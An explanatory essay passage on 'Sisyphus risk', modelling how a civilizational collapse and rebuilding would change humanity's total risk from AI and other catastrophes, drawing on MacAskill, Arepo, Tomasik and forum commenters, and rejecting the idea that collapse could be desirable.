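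Tomasik also suggests that having less oil might make a rebuilt world more democratic. Some political scientists think that oil wealth helps authoritarian governments, though others dispute this or attribute the link to authoritarian governments exploiting their resources faster. Scarcity could have the opposite effect if one government controlled the only good coalfield for a thousand miles. That government could sell fuel to its allies, deny it to its rivals and perhaps become the only power able to develop AI.

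A long recovery has its own dangers, because memory of the first civilization would fade and some of the safety research would decay. Natural disasters are a small part of the problem. Rodriguez uses an upper estimate for natural extinction of one in 870,000 a year, based on how long our genus has survived, which comes to about 0.03 percent over three centuries.

During a slow recovery, people are a greater danger than nature. Beckstead describes a "risky stall", in which science stops advancing but people can still use and spread existing weapons. In the electricity example, a society growing at 1.5 percent a year reaches 100 gigawatts 241 years later than one growing at 7 percent. If the chance of another global collapse is 0.1 percent a year, those extra years would carry about a 21 percent chance of one. Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times,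 but is much less confident about rebuilding many times.

The value of the extra time also depends on when it comes. A century without enough coal to make steel would do little for alignment, because nobody would have capable models to study and people would probably have more urgent problems. Twenty years with small models but too little electricity to train enormous ones could help much more. Researchers could test methods, find out how models fail and negotiate limits while the most dangerous systems were still out of reach. But depletion seems likely to add more time before researchers have models to study than after.

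## How much does a second run change the total risk?

A lost archive, a better constitution or a shortage of coal would change p2. The effect on humanity's overall chances also depends on how likely a collapse is and whether it comes before or after people have aligned advanced AI.

### If collapse comes first

Let s be the probability that civilization collapses before it develops advanced AI and later rebuilds. The first run then goes ahead with probability 1 − s, and the second run replaces it with probability s. The total risk from AI is

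(1 − s)p1 + s·p2.

The possibility of a second run changes the total risk by s(p2 − p1) compared with a world that never collapses. If s is 10 percent, p1 is 10 percent and p2 is 20 percent, the total is 11 percent. The second run is twice as dangerous as the first, but it adds only one percentage point because it probably never happens. If p2 were 5 percent, the total would fall to 9.5 percent.

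OscarD imagines a nuclear war just before superintelligence is developed, which would be a collapse of this kind. We don't know what values and institutions the survivors would have, so p2 could be higher or lower than p1.

The formula also assumes that survivors always rebuild. If they fail with probability f, the risk after a collapse is f + (1 − f)p2, because permanent failure to rebuild is itself an existential catastrophe. Suppose f is 5 percent, slightly more pessimistic than MacAskill's estimate. If p1 is 10 percent, collapse lowers the total risk only if p2 is below about 5.3 percent. The second run must therefore carry little more than half the risk of the first to make up for the chance that it never happens. If p1 is 50 percent, p2 only has to be below about 47 percent.

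### If collapse comes after alignment

In MacAskill's case, people have already survived the first run when a catastrophic setback forces them to go through another. If q is the chance of such a setback, given that the first run went well, the total risk is

p1 + (1 − p1)·q·p2.

The second term is the Sisyphus risk, which can't be negative.

MacAskill's first example uses figures from the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years was about one in six, or 17 percent. Ord attributed about 10 percentage points of this to AI and about 3 to engineered pandemics. If the risk is the same in both runs and q is 10 percent, the Sisyphus risk is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percent, and the total rises to about 18.4 percent.

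In his other example, p1 is 5 percent, p2 is 20 percent and q is 10 percent. The Sisyphus risk is then about 2 percent, which is 40 percent of the original risk from AI. If p2 were also 5 percent, the Sisyphus risk would be about half a percentage point.

These additions are small compared with the total, but they can greatly change how important a particular danger looks. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 0.1 percent, since even a terrible war would probably leave survivors who could recover. MacAskill supposes a 5 percent chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after people have developed human-level AI, and a 10 percent risk in the run that follows. That would add 0.5 percentage points, making the total risk from nuclear war six times Ord's estimate.

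One calculation can include both kinds of collapse. If s, q and p1 are each 10 percent and p2 is 20 percent, the total risk is 0.9 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.20) + 0.10 × 0.20, or 12.6 percent, ignoring any later collapses.

### How likely is a setback?

The Sisyphus risk is proportional to q, and MacAskill's 10 percent is a guess. If an aligned superintelligence prevented wars and pandemics, q would be close to zero. MacAskill thinks it is too optimistic to expect this in the first few decades, because several hostile governments might control such systems, and AI might make biological weapons cheap long before anyone could protect the whole population from them.

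One commenter thought 10 percent was too high for pandemics. Germs can't infect robots, which need mines and energy but no farms, and a small number of AI systems could preserve expertise in almost every field. This argument is convincing for a time when robots do most of the work, but less so for the first years after alignment, when there might be few of them. A war could destroy robots as well as people.

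Settlements in space would also reduce q if a disaster on Earth couldn't reach them, though other commenters expected them to take a long time to build. MacAskill suggests that a single, broadly trusted coalition controlling the leading AI would reduce q sooner, because fewer governments could start a global war. He acknowledges that the coalition could be incompetent or malevolent. Another commenter warned that nuclear-armed rivals might attack before any coalition became that powerful, even if they expected it to be benevolent. Trying to create such a coalition might therefore reduce q but increase s.

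### Repeated setbacks

A rebuilt civilization can collapse again. Suppose every run carries the same risk p, and every successful run has the same chance q of ending in a setback. Let E be the probability that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe.

A run ends in catastrophe with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q, it succeeds but a setback follows, and people are back where they started, facing the same eventual risk E. Otherwise they reach lasting safety. Therefore

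E = p + (1 − p)qE,

and solving for E gives

E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q).

If p is 10 percent, the chance of eventual catastrophe, E, is 11 percent when q is 10 percent, 18 percent when q is 50 percent and 53 percent when q is 90 percent. As q approaches 100 percent, so does E, for any p above zero.

If setbacks are fairly unlikely, repeated setbacks add little to the total risk. In MacAskill's example, with p1 at 5 percent and p2 at 20 percent, allowing any number of later setbacks raises the total from 6.9 to 7.1 percent. If q were 50 percent, allowing them would raise the total from 14.5 to 20.8 percent.

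We can also use the formula to compare reducing p with reducing q. If both are 10 percent, taking a percentage point off p lowers the total risk ten times as much as taking one off q, because p adds risk in every run and q adds risk only by causing extra runs. If both are 50 percent, it lowers the total risk twice as much. But q might be much easier to reduce, which the formula doesn't account for.

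### Is alignment a gamble or a puzzle?

All these calculations assume that the outcome of each run is independent of the others. Simon, a commenter on MacAskill's draft, raised the most important objection to this assumption. Seeing one toss of an ordinary coin doesn't help you predict the next, but if you know that a coin has either two heads or two tails, you can predict every later toss after seeing one.

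Alignment might be like the trick coin, in that either developers can align any AI with enough data or no amount of data is enough, and nobody yet knows which. If so, one success would show that alignment was possible, and the second run would carry no risk from this source.

As another commenter pointed out, most real cases lie between the two coins. Suppose the true risk is the same in every run and is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, so the expected risk in the first run is 10 percent. Of 1,000 civilizations in this position, all 500 that face no risk survive the first run, as do 400 of the 500 that face a 20 percent risk. In the second run, 400 of the 900 survivors, or 44 percent, face a 20 percent risk, so the expected risk falls to 8.9 percent.

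If the true risk is equally likely to be 0 or 100 percent, only those who face no risk survive, so survival lowers the expected risk from 50 percent to zero. If the true risk is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, survival lowers the expected risk from 50 to 18 percent.

In general, if m is the expected risk and v is its variance (the average squared distance of the possible risks from m), the expected risk after one success is

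m − v/(1 − m).

A success should change someone's estimate of the risk more when the risk levels they consider plausible are further apart. Someone confident that the risk is close to 10 percent should hardly change their mind, while someone who thinks alignment is either easy or nearly impossible should become much more optimistic.

The same point applies to the formula for repeated setbacks. With q at 50 percent, using the average risk of 10 percent gives an E of 18.2 percent. But if the true risk is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, the correct E is the average of its values at those two risks, which is 16.7 percent. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0 or 100 percent, the average is 50 percent, the same as it would be without setbacks.

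Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that a past without catastrophes that would have killed everyone is a good reason to think they are rare. Some think past survival is a misleading guide to risk because of the "anthropic shadow", the histories that nobody could have lived to observe. Thomas considers the shadow essentially irrelevant, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not easily have had different evidence. People who had aligned a superintelligence would also have better evidence than survival alone, because they would have seen it behave well.

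### When success is evidence

Simon's argument does not apply if civilization collapses before anyone has aligned advanced AI, because the rebuilt civilization would have no success to learn from. If a failed AI takeover caused the collapse, that would be a reason to expect more danger the next time.

The argument is also weaker if the second run uses different methods or people. A success would show that particular researchers could align a particular kind of AI, but a rebuilt society might develop another kind or be less careful with the same one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the second run is so different that the first provides no evidence about its risk. In the example where the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 100 percent, the expected risk after one success would then be 25 percent instead of zero.

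A success might also mean that the first civilization was unusually careful, which would fit MacAskill's argument from regression to the mean. A rebuilt civilization would not necessarily be as careful, so the same success can be much better news about alignment than about p2.

MacAskill accepted that Simon's point reduces the risk from a second run, but replied that if AI is bound to be either safe or disastrous whatever people do, alignment research today is pointless too. He argued that people should base their decisions on the worlds where effort can change the outcome. Another commenter disagreed, because if AI were sure to be safe, people should focus on the other catastrophes that could ruin the future.

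MacAskill also concluded that pandemics matter more by comparison, because surviving their risk once says less about whether a civilization would survive it again. Avoiding an engineered pandemic for fifty years does not stop someone from releasing a germ the year after. On Ord's figures, if surviving the AI risk once meant a civilization would always survive it, about 7 of the 17 percentage points of risk would remain in the second run, and the Sisyphus risk would fall from 1.4 to about 0.6 percent.

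### Following civilization through several collapses

Arepo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, has built more detailed models of repeated collapse. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* starts from the complaint that most discussions end when survivors have recovered modern technology, even though they would then face all its dangers again. Arepo defines success as becoming interstellar, with self-sustaining settlements around at least two stars, and the models treat a civilization that reaches this point as permanently safe.

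The simplest model treats civilization as a Markov chain, which means it is always in one of a few states and has fixed probabilities of moving to others that depend only on its current state. It can be struggling to survive just after a disaster, preindustrial, industrial, in the time of perils, or multiplanetary, with at least two settlements that could each survive alone. In the model, civilization eventually either goes extinct or spreads to other stars, and a takeover by misaligned AI counts as extinction.

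A more complicated version lets the probabilities change after each collapse. For example, the first rebuilt civilization would probably have coal, but later ones might not, and Arepo expects phosphorus reserves to run out around the second or third rebuilding. The earliest rebuilt societies might also be more cautious than ours and have a better chance. If the chances fall steeply after that, humanity has only a few attempts. A nuclear war that destroys machines and materials would then be much worse than a pandemic that leaves them for later civilizations to use.

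*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) drops the struggle for survival after a collapse, because people would almost certainly get through it, and separates our own time of perils from all future ones. Users can then give a rebuilt civilization different odds from ours, since it would have to survive its own version of the Cuban missile crisis to get back to where we are.

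*Two tools for rethinking existential risk* turns the models into calculators. The simple one is a web page where users enter a probability for each move between states. The full one is a program with about 65 required parameters, most of which set the shape of curves, such as how fast the yearly risk of extinction rises as technology advances. Arepo provides default values based on forecasts, expert estimates and the history of world GDP, and admits that the inputs are guesses. But donors who spend all their money on preventing extinction rely on similar guesses, and using a calculator at least requires them to write the guesses down.

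An early set of Arepo's own guesses gave these results:

| State | Chance of eventually becoming interstellar | Loss from moving there, as a share of the loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Current time of perils | 52% | None |
| Future time of perils | 28% | 47% |
| Industrial | 27% | 48% |
| Preindustrial | 23% | 56% |
| Multiplanetary | 78% | A gain of 50% |

On these numbers, a collapse to preindustrial technology would do a little over half as much damage to the long-term future as extinction. Most of that damage comes after recovery. Even a civilization that has returned to the time of perils has only a 28 percent chance of getting through it, because Arepo expects it to handle that period much worse than we will. Arepo warns against taking the figures too seriously, and other users got very different results.

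We can learn little from the models about why AI might be more or less dangerous the second time, because they leave out changes in values and represent AI only roughly. But a comment on MacAskill's draft suggests applying them to Sisyphus risk by reading "multiplanetary" as "after human-level AI".

### Could one collapse be nearly as bad as extinction?

Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, gives a simpler and gloomier argument. If civilization has a constant yearly risk r of collapse and needs N more years to become interstellar, its chance of getting there without a collapse is

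(1 − r)^N.

Arepo dates our time of perils from 1945. If the whole period lasts 120 years, we have about 40 left, and with r at 0.1 percent our chance of success is 96 percent. A rebuilt civilization would have to go through the whole period. It would also take longer because resources would be harder to reach, so Arepo multiplies the 120 years by a number called friction. The second civilization's chance is 84 percent if friction is 1.4, 62 percent if it is 4 and 15 percent if it is 16. With the highest friction, one collapse would destroy about 85 percent of our chance of success, so it would be almost as bad as extinction.

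A friction of 16 means spending 1,920 years in the time of perils, which is hard to believe. In Rodriguez's estimates, depleted resources and surviving equipment together at most double the time needed to industrialise. Arepo replies that leftover metal and machines would help only briefly, since much of the metal would corrode within about 500 years and recycling would gradually lose more. That is a good reason to worry about the third or fourth civilization, but a weaker reason to worry about one that recovers within a century or two.

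The formula also uses the same risk for every year of a slow civilization's development. This makes sense if the civilization has nuclear weapons throughout. If a lack of resources delayed its weapons as much as everything else, its risk in a typical year would be lower, and the extra time would add less to the total risk.

Arepo illustrates the argument with a civilization that lives on apples from an enormous tree and builds ever longer ladders to reach them. If the civilization collapses and has to start again, the low apples are gone. A commenter on *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* objected that the parable is about the difficulty of recovering, since people are fine once they have rebuilt the tall ladders. The commenter found it plausible that success would be harder after a recovery, but thought the parable didn't support this. The formula does support it, provided that reaching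 the high branches also takes longer the second time.

Arepo concludes that people who care about the distant future should work almost as hard to prevent collapse as to prevent extinction, and perhaps harder if collapse is more likely. Faster technological progress also looks better, since it shortens the time of perils and uses fewer resources along the way. But Arepo concedes that the argument is irrelevant if three conditions hold: human-level AI arrives in not much more than a decade, it kills everyone if it goes wrong, and it solves all our other problems if it goes well. The first condition now looks likely, but MacAskill doubts that AI going well would solve all our other problems.

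### Do ten-year setbacks matter as much?

One commenter on MacAskill's draft thought that even a ten-year setback might force people to repeat much of the time of perils. Smaller catastrophes are probably more common than those that set civilization back a century, so together they might matter as much. The commenter added that one would have to look at exactly what a smaller catastrophe had set back.

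*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* gives a rough calculation. If the yearly risk of a major collapse is 0.2 percent, an economic depression that delays progress by ten years adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse before humanity is multiplanetary. If a collapse would reduce our long-term prospects by 20 percent, the depression reduces them by 0.4 percent. Such depressions would have to be fifty times as common as major collapses to do as much harm.

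Large setbacks don't seem very common. In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo notes that, judging by world GDP, nearly all setbacks in modern times have set the world back by two years or less. GDP is a poor measure of technology, but wars and depressions usually set back knowledge even less than output.

For AI, a short setback would usually leave p2 close to p1, because most of the same people, laws and research would still be there. Suppose a ten-year setback before advanced AI has a 30 percent chance of happening and would raise the risk by 2 percentage points. It would add 0.6 points to the total, compared with one point from the collapse in the earlier example. That is substantial, but it depends on the assumed 2-point increase. A depression that bankrupted the leading AI companies might make the next attempt safer or more dangerous, and a war that left the great powers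 hostile to each other could raise the risk more than a much longer delay would.

Once people had built aligned AI, a ten-year setback would probably not cause a second run, because researchers would still be alive and copies of the aligned systems would be on many drives. The exception is a catastrophe that destroyed those systems soon after they were built, when few copies existed.

### Would a low p2 make collapse desirable?

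If the risk in the second run (p2) were well below the risk in the first (p1), a collapse before advanced AI would reduce the total risk. With p1 at 30 percent and p2 at 10 percent, the reduction would be 20 percentage points, or about 15 if there were a 5 percent chance that civilization never recovered.

For people now alive, a collapse would be a disaster on almost any estimate of AI risk. If it killed 90 percent of them, more than 7 billion would die. Reducing the risk of extinction by 15 percentage points would save about 1.2 billion lives in expectation, and even that overstates the benefit, because most survivors of the collapse would die before the second run began. The case for collapse therefore depends entirely on weighing the interests of people who might live afterwards against billions of certain deaths.

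Tomasik considers this problem in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay. Tomasik mainly wants to reduce suffering, and a future in which humanity spreads through space might contain a great deal of it. In a note added in 2015, Tomasik withdrew support for efforts to reduce existential risks other than AI. Yet Tomasik insists that nobody should support catastrophes, even if they turned out to be good for the far future. Tomasik argues that so many people care deeply about preventing them that working against those people would be unwise and ineffective, and recommends looking for improvements that everyone can accept.

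That reply is about cooperation, and many people would add that killing innocent people for a speculative benefit is simply wrong. The benefit here is very speculative because it depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure, and an error of a few percentage points in either could turn it into a loss. A collapse might also lead to another collapse, or to a dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanent.

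There are also far better ways to get the benefits a collapse might bring. If a second run would be safer because people had more time, governments could agree now to slow AI development. If it would be safer because survivors feared an arms race, leaders could read about that danger now and negotiate. Such agreements are difficult, but governments can try again if a treaty fails, and trying doesn't require most of humanity to die.
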